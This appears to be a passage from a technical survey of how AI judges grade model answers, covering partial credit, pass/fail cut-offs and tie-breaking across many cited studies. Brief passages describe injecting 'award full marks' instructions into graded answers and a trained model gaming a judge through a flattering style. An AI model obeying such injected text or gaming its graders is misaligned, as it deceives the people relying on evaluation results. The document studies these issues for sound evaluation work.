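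There is a good case for leniency here because the responses were long and chatty, averaging 734 characters for the warm models and 877 for the originals. One warm model was asked in which North African country the designer Yves Saint Laurent was born. It answered Oran, Algeria, which is correct, but added as a "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old, when in fact he grew up in Oran. Under the any-part rule, the response still gets credit because it answers the question correctly.

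The rule also applies to both versions of each model, and the study is mainly about the difference between them. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. Grading both versions with the same leniency should distort that difference less than it distorts either version's error rate.

The rule could still hide some errors. In part of the study, the question included a mistaken belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." A model that agreed with the user but mentioned Paris in passing might pass under a literal reading of the rule. If warm models do this more often than the originals, the real difference is larger than the measured one. Ibrahim and colleagues did compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on 235 responses from these tasks, a sensible precaution with such a loose rule.

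Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, take the opposite approach. They test whether models know the facts about English and Swahili that teachers of early reading need. One question asks for the Swahili term for the negated form of a verb, and the accepted answer is "ukanusho". The prompt instructs the judge to ignore differences in capitals, spacing and hyphens at either end of the answer, but to reject synonyms and paraphrases unless they are on the list of accepted answers.

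This rule is reasonable when the question tests for an exact word. The tested models also had to answer in one to three words, so the judge had little surrounding text to interpret. But the rule depends on a complete list of accepted answers. The prompt that generated the questions asked for variants in spelling, spacing and hyphenation but told the model to leave out synonyms, so the judge would reject a valid synonym because it wasn't on the list. During development, the researchers noticed that many models kept giving the same valid but unlisted synonyms. Most of the edits made by the second expert to review the Kiswahili questions added accepted answers.

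Judges sometimes disagreed even under this strict rule. Three judges from different companies graded every short answer, and all three agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili answers and 92.1% of the English ones.

On the Olympic question, a judge that followed the lenient prompt literally would pass "Athens, in 1900", and one that followed the strict prompt literally would fail "They opened in Athens in April 1896". Accepting any matching part is defensible when the question asks for a single fact and the answers are long, but not when it asks for two facts, because an answer with one of them wrong would still pass. Refusing synonyms is defensible for spellings, technical terms and version numbers if someone has checked the list of accepted answers against what models actually write.

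### Grading by points

For longer answers, an evaluator can split the reference into points and have the judge check them one at a time. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) does this for Korean civil and administrative cases. The tested model receives the facts and the claim and has to predict the court's final order, with reasons. The reference is a tree of the issues the court considered. In a life insurance dispute, for example, the insurer has to pay if the death was an insured accident, which depends on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external.

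An answer can earn up to 10 points. The right final order earns 5, and the other 5 are split equally among the N issues below the main claim in the tree. For each issue, the answer earns 2/N points for discussing it and a further 3/N for reaching the same conclusion as the court.

Suppose there are four issues. An answer predicts the right order, discusses three of the issues and agrees with the court on two:

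5 + 3 × (2/4) + 2 × (3/4) = 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8

The same reasoning with the wrong order would earn 3. An answer scores 5 if it gets the order right but none of the issues, or every issue right but the order wrong. A lawyer would probably find these two kinds of answer useful for different purposes, so it is worth reporting the three components alongside the total.

Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance, but it also works with numerical scores and with more than two graders:

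α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. With numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference, so one large gap counts more than several small ones. The scale is the same as kappa's, and a negative value means graders disagree more than they would by chance.

Two groups of lawyers graded 44 answers by points and agreed with an alpha of 0.87. The GPT and Gemini judges reached 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, while the smallest Gemma 3 model tested reached only 0.20. An issue-by-issue comparison with the lawyers showed that one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave credit too easily. It tended to treat similar legal concepts as the same, and it rarely denied credit that the lawyers had given. Splitting the reference into issues therefore limits the size of lenient errors but doesn't prevent them. In a case with four issues, wrongly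 crediting one in full adds 1.25 points.

The researchers also had the judges give each whole answer a single grade from 0 to 10, using the full court judgment as a reference. Judges agreed with one another more when they graded by points, which is evidence that this method is more consistent but doesn't show that it is more accurate. Grading by points also takes more computation, because the judge assesses each issue individually.

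When Lee and colleagues used the scheme as a reward to train a small model, the model became more accurate but discussed fewer issues, even though raising an issue never loses points directly. They suggest that wrong reasoning about a smaller issue damages the conclusions above it more than leaving the issue out, and that the model therefore learned to avoid doubtful issues.

### When the judge labels the whole answer

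A simpler option is to add "partially correct" to the list of labels and leave the decision to the judge. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, using Qwen 2.5 72B to judge students' short answers to science questions. The judge matched the human label 76% of the time when the only labels were correct and incorrect, but 57% of the time with five labels, which added partially correct, contradictory and irrelevant. Kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

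As with *ResearchRubrics*, some of this drop comes from having more labels. The judge most often confused "correct" with "partially correct", in both directions, and was more lenient than the human graders overall. It also frequently labelled irrelevant answers "partially correct", which gives them credit they should not get.

One possible cause is that the judge fills in gaps from the reference. Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with empty phrases such as "solution" or with instructions to award full marks. The judge rejected over 90% of these, but when it failed to reject one, it sometimes reconstructed a correct explanation from the reference and credited the student with it.

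Repeating the grading helped only a little. The researchers ran the judge ten times per answer and kept a grade only if enough of the runs agreed. At the strictest threshold, they kept 54% of the answers under the five-label scheme. The judge was right on 64.1% of those, so it was often wrong even when its runs agreed. Qwen 2.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. Still, an evaluator who adds a "partially correct" label should check that label separately, because overall agreement can look fine even when most of the partial credit goes to answers that shouldn't get it.

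### A label without credit: AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has a label for partly correct answers but gives them no credit. The original version had 6,000 questions with short, exact answers. The tested model receives instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge then gives each answer one of four labels. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

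An answer counts as "partially correct" here only if it is accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. "Greece, in the 1890s" would probably qualify. "Athens, in 1900" would be incorrect because it contradicts the reference. A judge could grade "Athens" either way, since it is accurate but only half complete.

The examples in the grading prompt don't make the boundary much clearer:

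- "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is version "1.5.0", although the prompt describes the answer as "correct but incomplete". Version numbers have to match exactly.
- "28.1 million" is partially correct when the reference is 28 (in millions), because it gives more detail than necessary.
- "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", although it also gives more detail than necessary.

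The rule about extra detail would make "They opened in Athens in April 1896" only partially correct, because it adds the month. But another example in the prompt gives full credit to an acronym followed by an unrequested explanation of what it stands for, so it is unclear which example is closest to a new answer with extra detail.

The prompt is clearer about an answer that contains a statement like "I don't know" followed by two possible names, one of them correct, which counts as not attempted. This removes the easiest way to gain credit by listing candidates, at least for models whose answers express their uncertainty.

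Jackson and colleagues calculate two main figures from the labels. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers and a abstentions:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. In both formulas, a partly correct answer, like an abstention, adds nothing to the numerator and one to the denominator. Replacing "I don't know" with "Greece, in the 1890s" therefore doesn't change a model's score on either measure, even if a user would prefer the vague answer.

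Take a model with 50 correct, 10 partially correct and 20 incorrect answers and 20 abstentions. Its index is 30 and its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. An evaluator who didn't want a separate label could count the ten partly correct answers as correct or as incorrect:

| The ten partly correct answers count as | Correct | Partial | Incorrect | Abstentions | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
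| partially correct | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20/50 = 40% |
| correct | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20/40 = 50% |
| incorrect | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30/50 = 60% |

Compared with giving partly correct answers a separate label, counting them as correct raises the index and counting them as incorrect lowers it, but the hallucination rate rises in both cases. Counting them as correct removes ten responses from the denominator, so the 20 wrong answers make up a larger share of what is left. Counting them as incorrect adds ten to the numerator without changing the denominator. The separate label always gives the lowest rate of the three treatments when there is at least one wrong answer and at least one partly correct one.

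A model can also appear to hallucinate more when it improves. If it learned to answer those ten questions precisely, its hallucination rate would rise from 40% to 50% even though it gave no more wrong answers than before.

Summaries of the benchmark can be unclear about how partly correct answers are counted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that launched the benchmark, describes the rate as the percentage of incorrect answers among incorrect answers and abstentions. Read literally, this excludes partly correct answers and gives 50% in the example above. The difference is small if few answers are graded partly correct. With one partly correct answer and 29 abstentions instead of 10 and 20, the three treatments would give 40%, 41% and 42%.

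The current version, described on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, dates from October 2026. Its index is called "Net Score", and it keeps partly correct answers in the denominator of the hallucination rate. It also drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

The lowest published hallucination rates are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon on its high setting. A much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8%, presumably because it often abstains. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Net Score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly. The hallucination rate divides these incorrect answers by the 21% of responses that are not fully correct, so it is roughly 57% (between 51% and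 63%, allowing for rounding), even though most of the model's answers are correct.

### When experts disagree about partial credit

People may disagree about the correct score for a partly correct answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners grade the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. Language models also graded these answers, using the same question, reference answer and official grading rules.

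Under the rules, the score depends on both the conclusion and the quality of the reasoning. An answer with the right conclusion can score anything from 0 to 10. It gets 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. An answer with a wrong conclusion but good reasoning gets 2 to 4, more than one with the right conclusion and unusable reasoning.

One answer reached the right conclusions but didn't cite the section of the law that is decisive according to the reference. The three examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. Three model judges, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All six graders noticed the missing citation but disagreed about how much it mattered, which the official rules don't specify.

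The model judges look accurate when compared with the examiners' average score of 5.3, but no examiner gave a score near 5.3. If half marks were a pass, one examiner would comfortably fail this answer and the other two would comfortably pass it.

The disagreement was confined to one of the three questions. On the other two, the examiners and the three model judges were equally consistent, with an alpha of 0.75 for each group. On the five answers to the disputed question, alpha was −0.34 for the examiners and 0.68 for the judges.

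Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the test to 26 model judges. On the three answers with the missing citation, 22 judges were closer to the two generous examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. Some applied their own grading rule. GPT-5.4 Mini gave these answers 7.5 or 8 because the conclusion was right, even when it noted that the reasoning was flawed or incomplete. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all 15 answers in the study either 3.5 or 7.5, which reduced a detailed scale to something close to pass and fail.

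The study had only 15 answers, three of them in dispute, so the exact proportions don't mean much. But it shows that a judge can agree closely with other judges and still reflect only one side of a real disagreement between experts. Choosing the judge that best matches the average human score would make this more likely, because a judge that graded like the strict examiner would match that average less well.

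### Saying what a full answer requires

Many of these disputes start with the wording of the question. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise that if the grading guidance requires at least two of five items, the question has to ask for two. Otherwise a model that gives one good item loses marks for missing a requirement the question didn't state. They also recommend having people or models answer the questions over two or three rounds before finalising them, and treating hard-to-grade answers as a sign that the guidance needs work.

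The question "Where and when were the first modern Olympics held?" can be answered with "Greece, in the 1890s". Asking for the city and year rules out that answer and makes it clear that "Athens" alone is incomplete. In the Thai exam, the question could have asked candidates to cite every section on which their conclusion depended, and the rules could have stated how much credit candidates would lose for omitting one.

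Grading guidance needs to define partial credit. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's example grading prompt uses P for partly correct answers and I for answers that are totally incorrect or "critically misleading". An answer like "Athens, in 1900", with the right city but the wrong year, could get either grade, depending on how misleading the judge considers the error. Rewording the question won't stop models from giving such answers, so the guidance for each question has to specify how a false element affects the grade.

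## What is lost when grades are collapsed into pass and fail?

Evaluators who use a four-point scale often still want a single pass rate. To get one, they choose a cut-off, the lowest grade that counts as a pass, and ignore differences between grades on the same side of it. On the 0–3 scale for the Olympic question, a cut-off of 2 passes both "They opened in Athens in April 1896" (3) and "Athens" (2), and fails both "Athens, in 1900" (1) and "Paris, in 1900" (0). With a cut-off of 3, "Athens" fails too, which amounts to an all-or-nothing policy on partial credit.

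### How a cut-off can reverse a ranking

Suppose that models X and Y each answer 100 questions, with these grades:

| Grade | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 30 | 25 |

The better model depends on the cut-off:

| What passes | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| only grade 3 | 50% | 40% |
| grades 2 and 3 | 60% | 70% |
| grades 1, 2 and 3 | 70% | 75% |

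X gives complete answers more often, while Y gives many that are correct but incomplete. Someone who needs both the city and the year would prefer X, and someone who can look up a missing year might prefer Y. With 100 questions, a gap of ten points could be due to chance, but the same percentages on several thousand questions would show a real difference in both directions.

Averaging the grades still involves a choice about how much weight to give each cut-off. The average is 1.80 for X and 1.85 for Y. Each average is the sum of the three pass rates in that model's column (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.70 for X), because an answer graded 2 passes two of the three cut-offs and an answer graded 3 passes all of them. Assigning different points to the grades would weight the pass rates differently. If one model had the higher pass rate at every cut-off, it would also have the higher average under any points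 that reward better grades. The order depends on the choice of cut-off or points only when the models swap places between cut-offs, as X and Y do.

A pass rate also misses changes in grades that don't cross the cut-off. If a new version of Y raised all 25 of its zeros to 1, its pass rate with a cut-off of 2 would still be 70%.

### Which judge errors disappear

Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026), in *RUMBA*, test how well chatbots remember what a user told them in earlier conversations. The benchmark has 1,543 questions about 85 long dialogues, in Russian and in an English translation. A judge compares each answer with a reference and chooses one of four labels:

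- 0: wrong or missing
- 1: incomplete
- 2: equivalent to the reference
- 3: the same key meaning, plus details that neither the question nor the reference supports

Labels 0 and 1 count as incorrect, and 2 and 3 as correct. Label 3 is not better than label 2, so averaging the labels would reward a model for adding unsupported details.

When grades are collapsed into pass and fail, an answer that omits a detail fails, but one that adds an unsupported detail passes. "Athens" would fail for leaving out the year, while "Athens in 1896, where Queen Victoria opened them" would probably pass. This is understandable, because the judge isn't given the dialogue and can't check whether an extra detail is true. But inventing facts about the user is a real fault in a chatbot, and the final accuracy figure doesn't reflect it.

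Shevtsova and colleagues used POLLUX, a model trained for judging, as the judge for Russian and DeepSeek-R1 as the judge for English. A linguist classified the cases in which a judge's label differed from the human one. The table below groups these errors by their effect on the outcome. In the table, "over-informative" means label 3.

| Judge's error | POLLUX (Russian) | DeepSeek-R1 (English) | Effect after collapsing |
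|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer judged incomplete | 9 | 30 | none |
| Correct answer judged over-informative, or the reverse | 10 | 19 | none |
| Correct answer judged wrong or incomplete | 21 | 10 | strict error |
| Over-informative answer judged wrong or incomplete | 16 | 1 | strict error |
| Wrong answer judged correct | 2 | 21 | lenient error |
| Wrong answer judged over-informative | 19 | 11 | lenient error |
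| Incomplete answer judged correct or over-informative | 0 | 4 | lenient error |
| Total | 77 | 96 | |

Collapsing the grades into pass and fail hides 19 of the POLLUX errors and 49 of the DeepSeek-R1 errors. The largest group of hidden DeepSeek-R1 errors is 30 wrong answers that it graded as incomplete, which don't affect accuracy because both grades count as fail. Accuracy is affected only when a wrong answer passes, as with the 32 that DeepSeek-R1 graded as correct or over-informative.

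DeepSeek-R1 makes more labelling errors than POLLUX (96 against 77) but fewer that change whether an answer passes (47 against 58). If only answers labelled 2 passed, DeepSeek-R1 would make more of these outcome-changing errors than POLLUX (53 against 33). The two judges graded answers in different languages, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it shows that accuracy depends on the cut-off as well as on the judge.

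The remaining errors favor English. POLLUX made 37 strict errors and 21 lenient ones, which lowers measured accuracy in Russian by about 1.0 percentage point. DeepSeek-R1 made 11 strict errors and 36 lenient ones, which raises measured accuracy in English by about 1.6 points. If the error rates were similar for all the tested systems, these errors alone would put English 2.7 points ahead. The reported language differences are smaller. Models that received the whole dialogue scored 1.7 points higher in English on average, and systems that retrieved stored memories scored 1.5 points lower. Shevtsova and colleagues rightly advise caution in comparing the languages.

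Grading errors that disappear when grades are collapsed into pass and fail can still mislead someone who wants to know why a system fails. An incomplete answer suggests that the system found the right memory but left something out, whereas a wrong answer suggests that it found the wrong memory or none. Anyone who used DeepSeek-R1's labels to decide what to fix would overestimate how many answers were incomplete.

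### Middle grades and malformed output

On a scale with an odd number of grades, the evaluator has to count the middle grade as either a pass or a fail. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, study how well ten models can tell, in six languages, whether their own answers are correct. They use a judge to determine which free-text answers are correct by scoring each one from 1 to 5. Scores of 4 and 5 pass, and scores of 1 to 3 fail.

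The researchers also graded a sample of answers themselves, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge had given 13 of these answers a 3, and the researchers considered 10 of those correct. Thirteen answers are too few to settle where the cut-off should be, but they suggest that this judge often gives a 3 to correct answers with some flaw, so counting a 3 as a fail is strict.

An answer also counts as incorrect when the judge's output is malformed and the program cannot extract a score from it. Yeom and colleagues describe this rule as a policy decision, not as evidence that the answers are wrong. It worked better than the rule for the middle grade. The sample contained 41 answers with malformed judge output, and the reviewers considered 32 of them incorrect.

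Inspect, by contrast, leaves such answers out of the average. In the earlier example with 10 unreadable verdicts out of 100, that gives 67%, while counting them as incorrect gives 60%. If 9 in 41 of those answers were correct, as in this sample, the true figure would be about 62%, which is closer to 60%. The proportion could be quite different for another judge or set of questions, so the rule should be chosen by checking the answers with unreadable verdicts.

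Counting scores of 3 and malformed output as incorrect can also affect comparisons. Together they make up 6.3% of the judge's results on LSQA, a set of questions about the culture and history of particular language communities, and 1.9% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. They are most common when the model was asked to answer in Hindi. The rule therefore lowers accuracy most for Hindi, even if some of these results occur because the judge handles Hindi badly.

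### What happened when one study removed the 0.5

Collapsing grades can change the ranking of judges as well as the ranking of the models they grade. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on tool use, in which a model answers a request by choosing software functions, supplying their inputs and running them in a suitable order. Six judges gave a model's plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects, such as whether it used the right tools. The paper measures how closely these grades matched the scores of a program that compared each plan with a known correct one.

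They then removed the 0.5. If the program's score was below 0.5, they changed the judge's 0.5 to 0, and otherwise to 1. The results, when the judges could see the correct plan, were as follows:

| Judge | Share of 0.5 verdicts | Match with three verdicts | Match after removing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
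| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B rises from fifth place to first. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.03, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Verma and colleagues conclude that the 0.5 grade carries useful information and recommend keeping it.

The recommendation may be right, but this experiment is weak support for it. The new value of each 0.5 depends on the program's score, so every 0.5 automatically counts as correct. A judge that answered 0.5 every time would look perfect. As expected, the two judges that used 0.5 most often gained the most. An ordinary evaluator doesn't have the program's score and would round every 0.5 the same way. The study also covers only six judges, too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and tool use may not resemble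 question answering.

The study allows a better test of an ordinary cut-off, because it publishes how often two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, gave each combination of verdicts. With three possible verdicts, they agreed 70% of the time. If 0.5 counts as a fail, they agree 73% of the time, and if it counts as a pass, 97%. But with the second cut-off, both judges pass more than 96% of everything they grade, so they would agree nearly as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.3 with either cut-off. Reporting only the raw percentage could therefore make the same two judges look mediocre or almost interchangeable, depending on the cut-off.

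### What a second cut-off reveals

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, describes mathematically what a pass/fail verdict leaves out. The paper assumes that a judge in effect scores each answer on an unreported scale and passes it if the score is above a cut-off. Suppose two models' scores are normally distributed and the cut-off is 60. One model has a mean score of 70 and a standard deviation of 20, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 40. Each mean is half a standard deviation above the cut-off, so both models pass 69% of the time.

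The second model's scores are a stretched version of the first's, with every distance from the cut-off doubled:

new score = 60 + 2 × (old score − 60)

A score of 50 becomes 40 and a score of 70 becomes 80. No score crosses 60, so no verdict changes, although the good answers are better and the bad ones worse. A second cut-off at 40, which separates partly correct answers from failures, makes the difference visible:

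| | Pass (above 60) | Partial (40 to 60) | Fail (below 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 70, standard deviation 20 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Mean 80, standard deviation 40 | 69% | 15% | 16% |

With one cut-off, the evaluator has one equation for two unknowns, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. In the example, that equation is (μ − 60)/σ = 0.5, which holds for both models and for infinitely many other pairs of μ and σ. The second cut-off adds another equation, which for the first model is (μ − 40)/σ = 1.5. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 20/σ = 1, so the only normal distribution that produces the first model's three percentages has σ = 20 and μ = 70.

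Cole proves that when a judge applies several criteria at once, even a complete record of which criteria each answer passed can't reveal a stretch around a single cut-off, because stretching doesn't change how the criteria are correlated. Under the normal assumption, one extra grade per criterion is enough to reveal it, but any criterion left with two grades still has the problem. The cut-offs also have to stay fixed between tests, because the evaluator could mistake a stricter judge for a change in the answers.

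In the experiment, a judge's verdicts served as the reward for training a small language model. Losing information is more serious here than in a one-off test, because training may push the model towards changes that the verdicts can't detect. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, gave answers 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of seven criteria. The problems came from MATH and SciBench, a set of university-level science problems. Cole estimated the underlying distributions from 8,192 early answers per benchmark, then stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5.

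None of the 14 stretches (seven criteria on two benchmarks) changed the pass/fail results, as the theorem requires, but all 14 changed the three-grade results. Given 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect each stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. This test uses the exact distributions, which a real evaluator would have to estimate, so a real evaluator would do worse. The experiment shows that pass/fail grading can miss such changes in realistic score distributions, but because the stretches were artificial, it doesn't show how often training produces them.

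The study also tested whether ordinary improvement can be described as a rise in one underlying quality that affects all the criteria. This was roughly true on MATH and SciBench, where the description predicted changes in grades during training much better than assuming no change. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on four criteria, its predictions were worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical answers may improve on one criterion at a time. The HealthBench result doesn't refute the theorem about stretching, which doesn't depend on this description, but it does limit the method for telling ordinary improvement from suspicious changes. The stretching experiment covered only MATH and SciBench.

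Some changes remain hidden whatever the scale. Any scale with a limited number of grades misses changes within a grade, such as when an answer already graded 0 gets worse. More importantly, a model might learn a confident or flattering style that raises its score on every criterion, in the same proportions as a real improvement would. An evaluator could not tell the two apart even with a continuous score. Cole constructed a pair of cases with identical grades on all seven criteria but a predicted difference of about 18 percentage points in accuracy. To detect such a difference, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the judge, such as questions whose answers a person or a program has checked.

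### The case for two grades

Despite these losses, using only two grades has advantages. The evaluator has to describe only one boundary, and the judge has fewer labels to confuse. Deng and colleagues' judge, for example, agreed less with human graders when it chose from five labels instead of two. If the result will be used only to decide whether an answer is acceptable, finer distinctions add work and give the judge more chances to make mistakes.

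An additional grade is informative only if enough answers receive it. In Cole's experiment, the judge used the middle grade for about 17% of its verdicts overall but for only 7% on one criterion. The estimated cut-offs also drifted during training by more than sampling noise would explain, and a finer scale has more cut-offs that can drift. Cole recommends at least three grades but sees no further benefit from a fourth or fifth in detecting stretches.

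Sometimes a yes/no judge leads to the same conclusions as a much finer scale. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) compares methods for detecting wrong answers from language models. Several of these methods sample ten answers to the same question and measure how much their meanings differ, on the theory that a model that keeps changing its answer is probably unsure. To test the methods, McCabe and Huang use a judge to identify which answers are wrong. The main judge rates an answer's consistency with the reference answer from 0 to 100, while a second version gives only a yes or no on whether the two mean the same. They found no qualitative difference in the results, which cover five models and six sets of questions.

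That is reassuring for anyone who needs only correct and incorrect labels. However, it doesn't compare two grades with 101, because the researchers also reduced the 0–100 ratings to two labels, counting an answer as correct if its rating was above 70. The study also compares detection methods, not the accuracy of the models that wrote the answers. A judge that was somewhat too lenient could raise every model's pass rate without changing which detection method ranks first, since all the methods are tested against the same labels.

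Asking the judge for two grades is also different from asking for four and collapsing them later. A judge limited to pass and fail may give "Athens" either grade, depending on how it interprets the instructions. If the judge can grade the answer as incomplete, the evaluator decides whether incomplete answers pass and can apply the same rule to all of them. But choosing among four grades is harder, so the better approach depends on whether the judge can tell the extra grades apart.

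### Keeping the original grades

An evaluator can turn grades into passes and fails at any time but can't recover the grades from the passes and fails, so it makes sense to store the judge's original label and explanation for every answer. It also makes sense to record malformed output separately instead of entering it as a zero. Other researchers can then apply a different cut-off without paying for the grading again. If several judges grade each answer, their individual grades are worth keeping too, since the result can depend on whether the evaluator collapses the grades before or after combining them.

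A four-point scale has only three possible cut-offs, so a report can easily give the pass rate at each. Model X's pass rates are 50%, 60% and 70%, and model Y's are 40%, 70% and 75%, so readers can see that the order changes with the cut-off. Where the labels don't form a single order, as in *RUMBA*, the number of answers with each label is more useful. Most readers will still want one headline figure, and the evaluator should choose its cut-off before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer of X could count only complete answers as passes, the developer of Y could also count incomplete ones, and each could truthfully claim to have the better model.

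## What happens when judges disagree or tie?

An evaluator who uses several judges, or runs one judge several times, has to turn several grades for the same answer into one verdict. When the grades differ, the evaluator needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change the result of a test even though the grades stay the same.

### Where ties come from

The most obvious source of ties is an even number of judges, since they can split equally on whether an answer passes. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges vote on individual assertions. If one judge is dropped, the other two tie on about 11% to 22% of the assertions, depending on which judge is missing.

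An odd number of judges rules out ties only if there are two labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that with three labels, five judges can split 2–2–1 and seven can split 3–3–1. On a four-point scale, three judges can split three ways, for example by giving an answer 3, 2 and 0.

Repeated runs of one judge can also tie, for example if four runs produce two passes and two fails.

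A judge comparing two answers may find them equally good. Some prompts let the judge reply "tie". Without that option, it has to choose one and may go by something irrelevant, such as which answer sounds more assertive. Evaluators often run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first then gives each answer one vote.

### Two worked examples

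For example, four judges grade the answer "Athens in 1896 or Paris in 1900" on the 0–3 scale for the Olympic question, with a cut-off of 2. Two give it a 3 because it contains the right city and year, and two give it a 1 because it also offers a wrong city and year. No grade has a majority. The median of an even number of grades is by convention halfway between the middle two, which here is 2. On this scale a 2 means that the answer leaves something out, which none of the judges thought. The median also passes the answer, although the judges were evenly split on whether it should pass.

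Suppose three judges give 3, 1 and 1. If the evaluator first collapses each grade to a pass or fail, the answer fails by two votes to one. If the evaluator averages the grades first, the result is 1.67, which is below the cut-off but passes because it rounds up to 2. Averaging first can also turn a pass into a fail. Grades of 2, 2 and 0 pass by two votes to one, but their average of 1.33 rounds to 1 and fails.

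| Rule | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse, then vote | tie | fail |
| Take the lowest grade | 1, fail | 1, fail |
| Take the median | 2, pass | 1, fail |
| Average and round | 2, pass | 2, pass |
| Vote on the grade, draw at random if tied | 3 or 1, pass half the time | 1, fail |

With an odd number of judges, converting the median grade to pass or fail gives the same verdict as converting each grade first and taking the majority, because the median reaches the cut-off exactly when more than half of the grades do. Using the most common grade instead of the median can give a different verdict. If the cut-off is 2 and seven judges give 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the most common grade is 1, a fail, although four of the seven judges passed the answer.

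### What each rule assumes

Taking the lower of two tied grades makes sense if passing a wrong answer does more harm than failing a right one, but it lowers the pass rate of every model that has ties. Taking the lowest of all the grades is much harsher, because a single strict judge can fail an answer. Each added judge also makes the test stricter.

The median only makes sense if the labels have an order. With CRAG's codes for human graders, one vote each for "missing" (0), "incorrect" (1) and "acceptable" (2) would give a median of "incorrect" only because its code is in the middle. Averaging also requires equal steps between grades.

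Breaking a tie at random treats the tied verdicts as equally likely to be right. It favours neither side over many items, but it adds noise, so a second analysis of the same votes may give a different result. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* avoids this noise by using the expected score, which is half a point when two labels tie and one of them is correct. An evaluator grading answers could similarly count a tie between pass and fail as half a pass.

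Breaking ties by a fixed order is reproducible but always favours the same judge or label. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a safety patch for fine-tuned models, uses the largest judge's label when its three judges all return different labels. This rule brings the reported tie rate close to zero, so the rate doesn't show how often the judges were split.

Sometimes a tie is broken by the order in which the answers happened to arrive. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a model answers each question about a video sixteen times, and the final answer is chosen by a vote among those attempts, with ties going to the option that appeared first. On one benchmark, 49 of 1,837 votes were tied, and breaking ties alphabetically would have changed the outcome of 26 of them. The paper calls its rule an artifact of sampling order and reports that alternative rules changed the size of its main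 effect but not the direction.

In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to break ties when combining models' forecasts, and found no fixed rule that beat random choice. Avoiding ties helped much more than changing the rule. With two models voting, 72 of 100 questions were tied, and the score varied by 0.209 depending on the tie-break rule, more than any difference between methods that the study reports. With three models, 28 to 32 questions were tied, and the score varied by at most 0.052.

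An evaluator can also report a tied item as unresolved. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) had 50 copies of a model vote on arithmetic questions and accepted an answer only if enough agreed. On multiplication, a stricter threshold raised accuracy among accepted answers from 0.61 to 0.88 but left more questions unanswered.

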